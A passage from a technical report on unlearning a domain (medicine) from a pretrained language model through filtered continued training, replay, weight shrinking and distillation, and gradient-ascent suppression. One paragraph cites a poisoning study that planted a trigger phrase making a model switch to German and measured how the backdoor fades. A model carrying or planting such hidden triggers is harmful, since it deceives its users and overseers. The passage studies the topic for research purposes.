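A better approach is to fit the last term directly to medical loss. The developer trains a filtered model and its control for a few thousand steps at a constant rate, subtracts the control's medical loss from the filtered model's, and fits B, E and β to the difference. Short runs leave B uncertain because a slowly rising curve could level off at many different values. The reference model helps because B should be close to the difference between its medical loss and the control's. Wang and colleagues similarly fitted the formula to a short run of Llama 3.2 1B on legal text and used it to predict a longer run. The method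 has not been tested on one subject taken out of familiar text.

### How long implanted knowledge lasts

The closest measurements of forgetting on familiar text come from facts that researchers taught a model. Chang and colleagues wrote 120 passages about invented people, places and events. They resumed OLMo's pretraining on its usual data and inserted some of the passages ten times each, 100 steps apart. They trained for another 1,500 steps without the passages and tracked the probability the model gave to the key phrases.

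The probability jumped at each insertion and fell back afterwards. The share of the gain that remained fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak (R² above 0.8 for exact and reworded sentences). The slope is the share lost with each tenfold increase in steps. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, on exact sentences from passages that Chang and colleagues repeated word for word. The last column gives their projected point of complete loss, converted from tokens to steps.

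| Pretraining before the test | Learning rate | Gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | Projected steps to complete loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 billion tokens | 0.00028 | 26% | 24,000 |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.000237 | 25% | 25,000 |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.000101 | 20% | 93,000 |

The latest checkpoint forgot more slowly because its learning rate was lower. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the later ones no longer forgot more slowly. Under the product rule, 25,000 steps at 0.000237 should correspond to about 59,000 steps at 0.000101, but the projection is 93,000. The projections of 25,000 and 93,000 steps are 17 and 62 times the 1,500 steps observed, so a small error in either slope could explain the difference.

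These runs are encouraging for filtered training because the model forgot while training on the same kind of text it had always seen, so forgetting does not require a new language or corpus. But the speed is probably the upper end of what a developer could expect, because the model had met each passage ten times and no other text supported it. When the insertions were paraphrases instead of copies, the slope for exact sentences at the middle checkpoint fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and on questions that combined several facts it was 15 per cent. By contrast, a model learns medicine from millions of differently worded documents, and the retained text still uses some of it.

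With batches one-sixteenth of the usual size and the same starting learning rate, the middle checkpoint was projected to forget the removed domain completely after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. The number of steps fell much less, from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Chang and colleagues did not examine whether the smaller batches harmed the model's other knowledge as much.

Implanted behaviours also fade, but less predictably. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed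 the poisoned text into the batches. In one version the rate fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues tested only three versions and did not draw a general rule from them, nor did they vary the learning rate in the clean stage. Because the curves crossed, the first thousand steps may be a poor basis for choosing between two pilots.

A developer can use the logarithmic shape to plan the length of a run. Measurements at 500, 1,500, 5,000 and 15,000 steps are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the developer can check whether the difference from the control is still growing by a steady amount each time. If it is, the next gain of that size will take about twice as many steps as all the training so far. The supply of retained text also limits the length of a run. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* had too little text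 for its search task, and its search scores tended to get worse late in the constant phase.

### What the final decay gives back

A loss measured at a high learning rate overstates how much a model has forgotten. At a constant rate the weights never come to rest. Each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction, so they jitter around a centre, and the jitter grows with the rate. By the curvature approximation used earlier:

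average loss ≈ loss at the centre + ½ × (sum over directions of curvature × variance of the weights)

Near a minimum the curvature is positive, so jitter in the weights can only add to the loss. When the learning rate falls, the variance of the jitter shrinks, and so does the extra loss. The remaining loss is the loss at the centre of the jitter, and only a shift of that centre counts as forgetting.

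Test scores can rise quickly when the learning rate is lowered. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three side branches from the main pretraining run of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a lowered learning rate, that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly soon after each decay began. The same happened in a later phase, when the rate was lowered after about 10 trillion tokens, and the gains were largest on tests that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. A developer who gave a model a medical exam during the constant phase might see a score near the reference model's, and then see it rise during the decay without any medical documents in the training data.

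Nobody seems to have measured how much the loss on a filtered subject falls during the final decay. The SlimPajama runs of Ibrahim and colleagues give a rough idea. In those runs, between 23 and 31 per cent of the temporary rise in Pile loss had gone by the end of training. Some of that recovery probably came from training on SlimPajama, which covers much of what is in the Pile.

The constants of Wang and colleagues separate the two effects. In the fit described above, lowering the rate from 0.0002 to zero reduces the loss by up to 0.053 nats on FineWeb, which is absent from the training data, and by 0.056 to 0.058 nats on Knowledge-Pile, which the model is training on. Annealing thus lowered the loss on the absent text by about nine-tenths as much as on the training text. By this estimate, a medical loss 0.20 nats above its starting value in the constant phase would finish about 0.15 nats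 above it.

A filtered domain might recover less during the final decay. In directions where the loss on the retained text has high curvature, gradients pull the weights back to the centre, and the jitter disappears as the learning rate falls. In directions that matter only for medicine, nothing pulls the weights back, so they wander, and lowering the rate leaves them where they are. If medicine had many such directions, the decay would repair general ability and leave most of the medical damage in place. The figures from Wang and colleagues give this argument little support, but they are a weak test of it because FineWeb and Knowledge-Pile overlap so much.

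To measure the effect of the final decay, the developer saves the filtered run and its control at the end of the constant phase, applies the same decay to both, and compares their medical loss and retained loss before and after. The reference model also needs a full decay, or its jitter will inflate the target.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the final decay multiplies the constant rate by 1 − √x, where x is the share of the decay completed. It lasts about 20 per cent as many steps as the constant phase. The rate falls to half after a quarter of the decay and to a tenth after 81 per cent. The Shopify team lowered the rate linearly to zero and resumed with the checkpoint's optimizer state. Training at the very lowest rates may be of little use. In the training of K2-V2, the overall size of the weights stopped changing below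 a rate of 0.0000015, which the team thought might reflect the limits of numerical precision.

To decide when to stop, a developer can copy the branching used for LLM-jp-4, returning to the undecayed checkpoint after each test. Suppose the constant phase lasts 100,000 steps, with branches at 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000, and each decay is 20 per cent as long as the training before it. The branches add 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, or 35 per cent of the constant phase, and the control run needs the same extra steps. It takes less compute to compare the filtered run with the control during the constant phase, where most of the jitter cancels, and decay only the most promising pair. The developer must filter the text used in the decay as strictly as the rest, because a model at a low learning rate can still learn from any medical documents the filter misses.

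## Choosing the text to train on and what to replay

Every filter misses some documents from the removed domain, and these matter more than their number suggests. Developers using replay have found that a little old text preserves a great deal of old knowledge. A developer who wants a model to forget one domain therefore needs to replay text from the others to preserve what the model knows about them, while keeping text from the removed domain out of training.

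### How little old text it takes

Ibrahim and colleagues warmed the learning rate of their 405-million-parameter model back up to its original peak and varied the amount of replay. Replayed Pile tokens replaced new ones, so every run used the same compute. The table gives the final losses and the share of the gap between the starting Pile loss (2.17 nats) and the reference models' loss that each run closed.

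| Replay | Pile loss after German | Share of the gap closed | German loss | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Share of the gap closed | SlimPajama loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 77% | 1.11 | 2.44 | 79% | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 37% | 1.12 | 2.26 | 26% | 2.50 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 22% | 1.12 | 2.23 | 18% | 2.51 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 16% | 1.13 | 2.21 | 12% | 2.51 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 9% | 1.16 | not tested | | |
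| 50% | 2.24 | 4% | 1.22 | 2.16 | −3% | 2.54 |

In the German run, 1 per cent replay, or 2 billion tokens, prevented 0.73 nats of forgetting, about half of the total. Raising replay from 1 to 50 per cent prevented only another 0.59 nats. In the weaker switch to SlimPajama, 1 per cent prevented two-thirds of the forgetting. Replay also worked in the larger, 10-billion-parameter model, where 5 per cent cut the share of the gap closed from 70 to 12 per cent.

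In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) tested larger amounts of replay. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, in that order. At 560 million parameters, the final English loss was 4.20 nats without replay, 3.53 with 25 per cent replay and 3.12 with 50 per cent. Replay protected English less than these figures suggest, because the models with replay already had a lower English loss before the French stage, when there was no earlier language to replay. From that point, English loss rose by 0.90 nats without replay, 0.63 with 25 per cent and 0.57 with 50 per cent. In the 6-billion-parameter models, it rose by 0.10 nats or less with or without replay.

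Their general tests included PubMedQA, a set of questions on biomedical research, which gives a rare glimpse of a medical skill during continued pretraining. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 after the German stage without replay and 73.2 with 25 per cent replay. A model trained on all three languages together scored 73.9. Ordinary English web text was therefore enough to preserve most of the skill. The replayed text was unfiltered, though, so the protection may have come from the medical pages in it or from the rest. (The run with 50 per cent replay scored only 64.9, so single scores on this test are noisy.)

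### Leakage works as replay

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) writes the loss on a mixture as follows, where p is the share of old text:

mixed loss = (1 − p) × loss on new text + p × loss on old text

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* treats the second term as a penalty for forgetting, weighted by p. The penalty is the same whether the developer mixed in the old text on purpose or a filter let it through.

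Suppose medicine makes up 2 per cent of a corpus and the filter catches 95 per cent of it. Of every 1,000 tokens, 20 are medical and the filter removes 19, which leaves one medical token in 981, or about 0.1 per cent. With the batch size Ibrahim and colleagues used, about one sequence in every batch would still be medical, and the model would train on about 300 million medical tokens over the whole run.

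The next table repeats the calculation for better filters. Its last column shows how much of the gap the German run closed when the Pile was at the same fraction of its original density.

| Medical text caught | Medical share of each batch | Density compared with pretraining | Medical tokens left in a corpus of 300 billion | Gap closed in the German run at that density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 300 million | 22% |
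| 99% | 0.02% | 1% | 60 million | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 6 million | not measured |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77% |

If the analogy holds, even a filter that catches 99 per cent of the domain would halve the forgetting. Nobody has tested whether the German result carries over to a single topic. In the top row, the Pile filled 5 per cent of each German batch, while medicine fills only 0.1 per cent of a filtered batch, so its gradients are a much smaller part of each update. German text also changes the weights much more than familiar text does. The documents a filter misses probably look more like ordinary text than the rest of the domain does (a news story about a hospital, say), so training on them may rehearse everyday medicine more than pharmacology.

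A small calculation shows where a leak would do the most harm. Take one weight, and suppose that medical loss is lowest when the weight is 1 and retained loss is lowest when it is 0. Let a and b be the curvatures of the two losses, and let w be medicine's share of the training tokens. The weight settles where the two pulls balance:

settled weight = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

The table compares w = 2 per cent, before filtering, with w = 0.1 per cent afterwards.

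| Medical curvature relative to retained (a / b) | Weight before | Weight with the leak | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1% |

The leak hardly matters for a weight that the retained text also pulls on, but it holds in place the weights that only medicine uses, which are the ones selective forgetting needs to move. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a study of when to add specialist text to training, uses a similar model in which each kind of text has some features that the other doesn't affect. For such a feature b is zero, and without weight decay any leak would eventually restore the weight completely. Decay, which this calculation leaves out, would pull the weight towards zero.

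A developer can measure the effect of leftover medical text by adding known amounts back to the filtered corpus, for example at 1 and 5 per cent of the original density, and comparing the losses on medical text. Short runs may be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appeared very early in training. If small amounts make a difference, a stricter filter is justified, even though it will also discard neighbouring text.

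### Rules that pick the hardest text

Some training programs choose documents by how badly the model predicts them, which would make leakage worse. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) borrows a schedule from flashcard software. The program scores the model's recall of each document from its perplexity and uses the score to schedule the next review. After a good score, the gap between reviews grows from 1 step to 6, and then by a multiplier that starts at 2.5. After a poor score, the document is due again at the next step.

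In one experiment, a 1.1-billion-parameter model continued training on new Wikipedia text, with up to 20 per cent of each batch from older text, and was tested on questions about the older text. Accuracy fell from 54.3 to 11.7 per cent without replay. It was 25.2 per cent with randomly chosen replay, 27.4 per cent when the program always picked the hardest documents, and 49.0 per cent with the review schedule.

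These scores are weak evidence. The questions were multiple-choice in the style of MMLU, which has four options, so a score of 11.7 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing and suggests that the model had trouble with the format. When Atreya and colleagues varied the replay share, the model trained with the schedule scored 49.6 per cent at 20 per cent replay, but only 23.4 at 35 per cent and 27.4 at 95 per cent. If the schedule itself protected knowledge, replaying more old text should not have lowered the score so sharply.

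The schedule could still undo some of the forgetting. As a model forgets medicine, its perplexity on a leaked medical document rises, and the schedule would replay that document at every step until the model had relearned it. The same rise can help to find leaks. If the developer scores a sample of the retained text with checkpoints from the filtered run and its control, a document whose loss has risen only in the filtered run is probably one the filter should have caught.

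### Protecting everything else

A developer who continues training on the same kind of text as before needs no separate replay, because the filtered corpus already covers everything except medicine. If most of the training text is new, the developer needs to replay old text too, and must filter it the same way as the new text.

The replay rates of 5 and 25 per cent that Ibrahim and colleagues settled on are a starting point. They also mention a laboratory that used 60 per cent in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. Abbes and colleagues calculated that 25 per cent replay raises the compute per new token by a third and 50 per cent doubles it. They concluded that low replay rates are a better use of compute than a larger model, but high rates are not.

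Replay can also go wrong. In the experiments of Atreya and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.6 per cent on school mathematics problems before the update. It scored 38.8 per cent after training without replay, 6.8 per cent with random replay and 76.7 per cent with the review schedule. Each method had only one training run, so the collapse with random replay may have been a failure of that run. Even so, a developer should test general ability before assuming that replay has protected it.

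The closest permitted neighbour of the removed domain needs the most care. When the removed domain is medicine, the model's knowledge of biology has to be protected, but training on biology may also preserve its medical knowledge. In training from scratch on filtered text, Shilov and colleagues gained almost nothing by also dropping the neighbouring subjects, which is reassuring. A finished checkpoint may behave differently, because the neighbouring text only has to maintain existing medical features, not build them.

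Adding more biology text can also leak more medical text into training, since a filter for medicine probably makes many of its mistakes in biology. If half of the missed medical text is in biology papers, doubling their share raises the leak from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of tokens. The developer should therefore start with biology at its ordinary share and raise it only if biology loss exceeds the limit.

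Before the run, the developer can compute the dot product between the gradient on each retained source and the gradient on medical text that isn't part of the final test. If it is positive, a small gradient step on that source should lower medical loss. AdamW rescales gradients, so it is more reliable to train a separate copy of the model briefly on each source and measure the change in medical loss. A source that greatly lowers medical loss but does little for general ability is a candidate for removal.

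Abbes and colleagues tried to limit forgetting by making the gradients of different batches point the same way. They used a procedure called Reptile, which in theory favours weights with this property. Every 500 batches, it kept one-tenth of the change in the weights over those batches and undid the rest. With 25 per cent replay at 6 billion parameters, adding Reptile lowered the final English loss from 1.30 to 1.11 nats. It is probably a poor choice for a developer who wants forgetting, because it also undoes nine-tenths of the drift in weights that only medicine uses.

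### Replay that the model generates itself

A developer without the original training text might generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted a frozen copy of the model with only the start-of-text token and sampled each next token in proportion to the model's probabilities. They mixed the generated text into further training and found that it protected old abilities about as well as real pretraining data.

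They also tried penalizing changes in the model's predictions. At each position in the replayed text, they added to the loss the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model in training are from those of the frozen copy. On text that the frozen copy wrote, this penalty has the same average gradient as ordinary next-token training, but it is less noisy because it uses all the probabilities rather than only the sampled token. When a 205-million-parameter model was trained further on mathematics, the penalty reduced forgetting the most, and ordinary training on replayed text came close behind.

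Either version would preserve the removed domain, because the frozen copy retains its medical knowledge and generates medical text about as often as such text appeared in its training data. Marek and colleagues print the openings of three samples from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One is the title of a randomised controlled trial, which a medical filter would have to remove. The other two are the start of a piece on Cinderella and the start of a computer program.

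Replay could bring in more medical text than the filter misses. Marek and colleagues usually made the replay batch a quarter the size of the batch of new text, so a fifth of all tokens were replay. If 2 per cent of the replay samples were medical, medical text would make up 0.4 per cent of all tokens, four times as much as the 95 per cent filter lets through. They also weighted the replay loss up to ten times as heavily as the loss on new text. At the highest weight, medical text would have 1.8 per cent of the total weight, close to its 2 per cent share in pretraining, and filtering the new text would achieve very little.

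Filtering the samples is harder than filtering documents. In most of these experiments a sequence had only 256 tokens, which gives a classifier little context. Samples can also describe drugs or trials that never existed. A filter that looks for known facts would miss these samples, even though training on them rehearses medical vocabulary and style.

The KL penalty causes another problem because it preserves predictions for tokens that never appear in the text. Suppose a sample from a novel contains the phrase "the doctor gave her a smile". The filter keeps it because nothing in it is medical. But after "gave her a", the frozen copy also gives some probability to drug names, and the penalty trains the model to keep those probabilities. A developer would have to leave such positions out of the penalty or use ordinary next-token training, which trains the model only on the words in the sample.

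Next-token training works best on text the model already knows. When Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model on hardware code, replaying a different model's pretraining text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. The KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting. If the developer has the model's own pretraining text, the safest choice for selective forgetting is therefore to filter that text and train on it with the ordinary loss.

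Even well-filtered text may help the model retain the removed domain. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) analyses how mixing random or generic data into training can reduce the forgetting of memorised facts. If general text helps a model retain unrelated facts, replay will always preserve some medical knowledge.

### Familiar or unfamiliar text

Unfamiliar text causes more forgetting, but the forgetting is less selective. Ibrahim and colleagues' model lost nearly 5 points on English tests when its training switched to German, and 25 per cent replay prevented about 3 points of that loss. Familiar filtered text would do much less general damage, but it would also change the weights little.

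A compromise is to combine unfamiliar text with filtered replay. The new text would push the weights, and the replay would repair everything except medicine. This has three practical advantages over familiar text alone:

- New material competes for the model's capacity, which familiar text hardly does.
- If old text fills only a quarter of each batch, the filter's misses fall from 0.1 to 0.025 per cent of tokens, as long as the new text has almost no medicine in it.
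- Some kinds of text, such as source code or mathematics, contain little medicine to begin with, so fewer documents depend on the filter.

Training on foreign-language text is riskier. German web pages include plenty of medicine, and a filter built for English would miss much of it. The model may then carry what it learns from one language to another.

Nobody has tested the combination on a single removed subject. Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment comes closest, but its English replay did not exclude any subject.

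The order of the text probably matters as well. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports over 250 runs, mostly on a 630-million-parameter model that had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The model was then trained on about 21 billion more tokens, and the runs varied when the mathematical text appeared but not how much of it there was. Concentrating the mathematics at the end, without web text alongside it, gave a higher final loss on web text under both a decaying and a constant learning rate. Mixing in web text helped the model learn mathematics when the rate decayed throughout, but hurt when the rate was constant.

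For selective forgetting, this suggests training on the unfamiliar text first and finishing with filtered familiar text, so that the last stage repairs general ability. The learning rate should still be high when training switches to the familiar text. In all 19 sweeps, the best results for the mathematics came from decaying the rate only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the steps after that text entered training. The developer should record medical loss before and after the repair stage, since the repair could restore medical knowledge through shared features or through medical text that leaked past the filter.

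The subjects should stay mixed within each stage. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried training a model on SlimPajama one source at a time, and they advise against it because the results were poor. A model trained this way would forget each retained subject as it moved on to the next.

### Why a domain learned during pretraining resists

How a model learns a subject affects how well it retains that subject. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million parameters in three stages. They pretrained the models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on text about music until the loss on it stopped improving, and then trained them on 200 million tokens of chemistry text to make them forget the music. For some models, they also mixed part or all of the music text into the pretraining data.

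After the music stage, all the models predicted music about equally well. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less. This advantage persisted when every model saw the music text exactly once, with some of it moved from the music stage into pretraining. Here the models with more early exposure were worse at music before the chemistry stage but better at it afterwards. *Mix Early, Forget Less* (2026) reports the same effect when domain text makes up a few per cent of the pretraining mixture. It also finds that replay and dropout during the later training further reduce forgetting.

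This is discouraging for a developer who wants a finished model to forget medicine. The early exposure in these experiments was at most 300 million tokens. A subject that makes up 2 per cent of a 300-billion-token corpus accounts for 6 billion tokens, spread over all of pretraining, which should make it about as resistant to forgetting as a domain can be.

Feng and colleagues suggest on theoretical grounds that early mixing lets a model store an ability in specialised features, which later training interferes with less. If a model stores medical knowledge that way, gradients from the retained text would barely change those features, and only weight decay, random drift and any leaked medical text would affect them.

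The finding also affects the choice of a test model. A fairer test of the method mixes an invented subject into a small model's pretraining data from the start, at the same density as the domain to be removed has in the real corpus. Teaching the subject in a short extra stage after pretraining would take less compute, but the model would then forget it more easily when trained on other text than if it had learned it throughout pretraining. The developer would therefore overestimate how well the method works.

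## Adding noise, weight shrinking or suppression when the schedule is not enough

A schedule may not be enough, because knowledge that a model learned throughout pretraining can lie in weights that further training on the retained text barely changes. A developer can move every weight away from its old value, so that further training has to rebuild the model's abilities without the removed domain. The developer can also train on the removed domain itself to make the model predict it worse.

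### Knowledge that survives in the old weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, measured how much a model's old weights help it relearn a removed domain. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model further until its predictions closely matched the reference model's in both languages. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the reference learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did.

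The matching run raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak of 0.0004, then lowered it on the usual cosine schedule, over about as many tokens as pretraining had used. Even with a direct signal about how to predict Korean, it left the knowledge easy to recover. But each batch held up to 1.3 million tokens, so the run had only about 1,500 steps if every sequence was full length, and weight decay would have shrunk an unused weight by about 3 per cent. A run of 100,000 steps might remove more.

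### Shrinking the weights and rebuilding the model

Lee and colleagues turned this result into a method called UNDO, which works as follows:

1. **Suppress.** Train the model briefly to predict the removed domain badly. In the language test, 100 steps of training towards a uniform guess raised Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, while English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.
2. **Damage.** Make a copy of the suppressed model, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
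3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's probabilities for every next token. Stop when it regains 95 per cent of the suppressed model's performance on retained text, or after one pass through the pretraining corpus.

The damage follows this formula:

new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random value

The random values come from a standard distribution for initialising networks. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 with β = 1 the copy starts again from random weights. In Lee and colleagues' sweep, α largely determined both the resistance to relearning and the compute needed for repair. The noise scale β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked. Weight decay shrinks weights too, but slowly, and during a filtered run, training on the retained text maintains the weights that text uses. Shrinking all the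 weights at once also weakens shared weights, which the model then has to rebuild.

Lee and colleagues retrained each model on the removed domain and scored its robustness from 0 (the suppressed model) to 1 (a model trained from scratch on filtered data). For Korean, robustness and compute rose roughly in proportion as α increased, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In a second test, where a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, α had to reach about 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus in the Korean test and 20 per cent in the arithmetic test. The strongest settings matched the filtered model's robustness with 60 to 80 per cent of its compute, a modest saving over training from scratch.

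The method struggled on Gemma-2-2B, a public model of 2 billion parameters, because there was too little text for the repair. Lee and colleagues had 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion that the model had originally trained on. These are its scores on MMLU after shrinking without noise and then distilling:

| α | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
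| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

With α = 0.6, the model did no better than guessing. At α = 0.25 it resisted relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity better than a suppressed model did, but other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and retained ability. If the 20 to 35 per cent figure applied to this kind of model, repair at α = 0.6 would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion in Ibrahim and colleagues' SlimPajama runs.

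The teacher gives the copy a full set of probabilities at every position. It also allows distillation on unfiltered text, because its predictions for the removed domain are already poor. But any knowledge that the suppression missed can still pass to the copy. In the arithmetic test, the teacher with the worst balance between kept and forgotten skills also produced one of the less robust students. A developer who already has filtered text could try shrinking the weights and then training normally, with no teacher. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably need more tokens.

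### Suppression steps between ordinary training steps

A filter sets aside the text that a suppression signal needs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used it while training models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, with medicine as the test domain. Their classifier removed the most medical documents in a collection of educational web text, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. The top 5 per cent became the suppression set. Once every 50 training steps, the model took an extra step on this set with the sign of the loss reversed, a technique known as gradient ascent. For plain gradient descent, the two updates are:

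ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on filtered text

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here θ is the weights, η is the current learning rate and c is the suppression strength, which was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest. The optimizer keeps separate running averages for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi trained a 113-million-parameter model with shared averages, its loss on biology papers ended 25.6 nats above an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.57 nats with separate averages. Nearly all the extra medical loss also vanished within a few steps of retraining.

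They then retrained each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The last three columns show, in nats, how much suppression raised the loss above that of filtering alone. General loss is measured on held-out web text, and the other two on the correct answers to test questions.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed with suppression | Added general loss | Added biology loss | Added medical loss |
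|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 0.05 | 0.52 | 2.55 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 0.05 | 0.43 | 2.95 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 0.06 | 0.30 | 3.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 0.03 | 0.15 | 2.82 |

Suppression tripled the retraining needed at the smallest size and multiplied it by 20 at the largest. It was also more selective in larger models. The added biology loss was a fifth of the added medical loss at 113 million parameters and a twentieth at 1 billion, though the weaker setting for the largest model may explain part of that difference. Filtering also raised biology loss, because a 20 per cent cut removes plenty of biology. At 1 billion parameters, filtering alone raised it by 0.44 nats, more than suppression added on top.

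The amounts of retraining are small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens for the largest model are about 51 batches, or 0.01 per cent of its pretraining. Loss before retraining is also a poor guide here. At 521 million parameters, suppression left PubMed loss 11.1 nats above the unfiltered model's, while filtering left it 0.23 above. By the share-of-the-gap formula, suppression closed almost 50 times the gap, so the formula cannot measure progress for this method.

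### What would carry over to a finished checkpoint

Almost all these models trained only on filtered text, so suppression hindered learning that had barely begun, whereas a finished checkpoint already contains medical knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a fully trained 521-million-parameter model, it needed only 1.06 times as many PubMed tokens as after filtering alone. Suppression interleaved with training had multiplied the number by 13.5 at that size. The late version replaced the ordinary training steps, about 50 for every suppression step, with a penalty for changing predictions on retained text. The contrast suggests that the ordinary steps matter, and continued training on filtered text would supply them.

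Suppression can also start late. When it began 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, with the same number of steps packed closer together, the 521-million-parameter model needed 16 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Loss on biology rose more, to 1.02 nats above the unfiltered model's instead of 0.70. By then the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate to just under half its peak, and the rate kept falling to a tenth of the peak. Suppression may therefore work without a full rewarming, which would avoid some of the general damage that a high peak causes.

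The closest case to a finished checkpoint comes from Glarou and Jaggi, who trained 113-million-parameter models on unfiltered text and began suppression at the same late point. These models had learned medicine and were still training on it. Suppression made them harder to retrain too, but for a given rise in general loss, the gain was much smaller than with filtering. Glarou and Jaggi warn that larger models may have the capacity to keep medical knowledge despite suppression.

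A pilot on a real checkpoint would add suppression steps to the filtered run and compare it with an otherwise identical run without them. The learning rate for suppression is a multiple of the ordinary learning rate, so suppression weakens automatically during the final decay.

### Reversing a method that prevents forgetting

Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on one task after another without forgetting. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, used its standard tools for the opposite purpose, to make image generators forget a chosen concept. Training maximises:

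log-likelihood of surrogate images − λ × Σ ½ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² + log-likelihood of replayed images

- The surrogate term trains the model to generate something else when a prompt asks for the unwanted concept. Heng and Soh used random pixels in place of aeroplanes, and pictures of an ordinary middle-aged man in place of a famous actor.
- The penalty holds each weight θᵢ near its original value θᵢ*. Its strength depends on Fᵢ, the average squared gradient for that weight, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to it. The overall setting λ scales the whole penalty.
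- The replay term trains on images of the other concepts, which the model generated before the forgetting began, so the method needs none of the original data.

Heng and Soh removed or weakened these parts in a model trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include aeroplanes. The table shows how likely an independent classifier was to recognise an aeroplane when the model was asked to generate one. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality on which lower is better, for the other nine classes.

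| Setting | Probability of an aeroplane | FID of the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 9.7 |
| λ = 10 | 0.16 | 9.1 |
| λ = 100 | 0.24 | 8.3 |
| λ = 1 | 0.70 | 19.3 |
| λ = 10, no replay | 0.74 | 126 |

Without replay, image quality collapsed, and the model still drew many recognisable aeroplanes. In a filtered run, the retained text already serves as replay.

The penalty is more interesting here because it has the same form as the curvature formula for forgetting. Heng and Soh average Fᵢ over all concepts, including the unwanted one, so the penalty also protects some of the weights that should change. If a developer working with text computed Fᵢ on filtered text only, the penalty would resist changes that harm retained abilities and leave the weights used only for medicine free to change. This variation is untested and would require storing two extra numbers for every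 weight.

The surrogate is less useful for language models, which compute the likelihood exactly. Heng and Soh needed it because their image models provide only a lower bound on the likelihood, and lowering that bound does not guarantee that the likelihood falls. Glarou and Jaggi tried a kind of surrogate, training the model towards the medical predictions of a small model that had seen only filtered text, but plain gradient ascent gave more resistance for the same general loss.

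The method removed specific concepts, such as a named actor, better than diffuse ones. When Heng and Soh tried to remove nudity, the model still produced it for prompts that named an artistic style associated with it, and two competing methods did better. Medicine is similarly diffuse, since it turns up in novels, sports reports and chemistry. The penalty also keeps the weights close to their starting values, and the Korean experiment suggests that knowledge survives there. Heng and Soh judged forgetting by the images their models generated, which would not reveal such knowledge.

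### Forgetting everything except one domain

The method in *Exclusive Unlearning* needs no examples of what to forget. The developer chooses text to keep, and training minimises:

λ × average log-likelihood of text the model generates itself + (1 − λ) × loss on the text to keep

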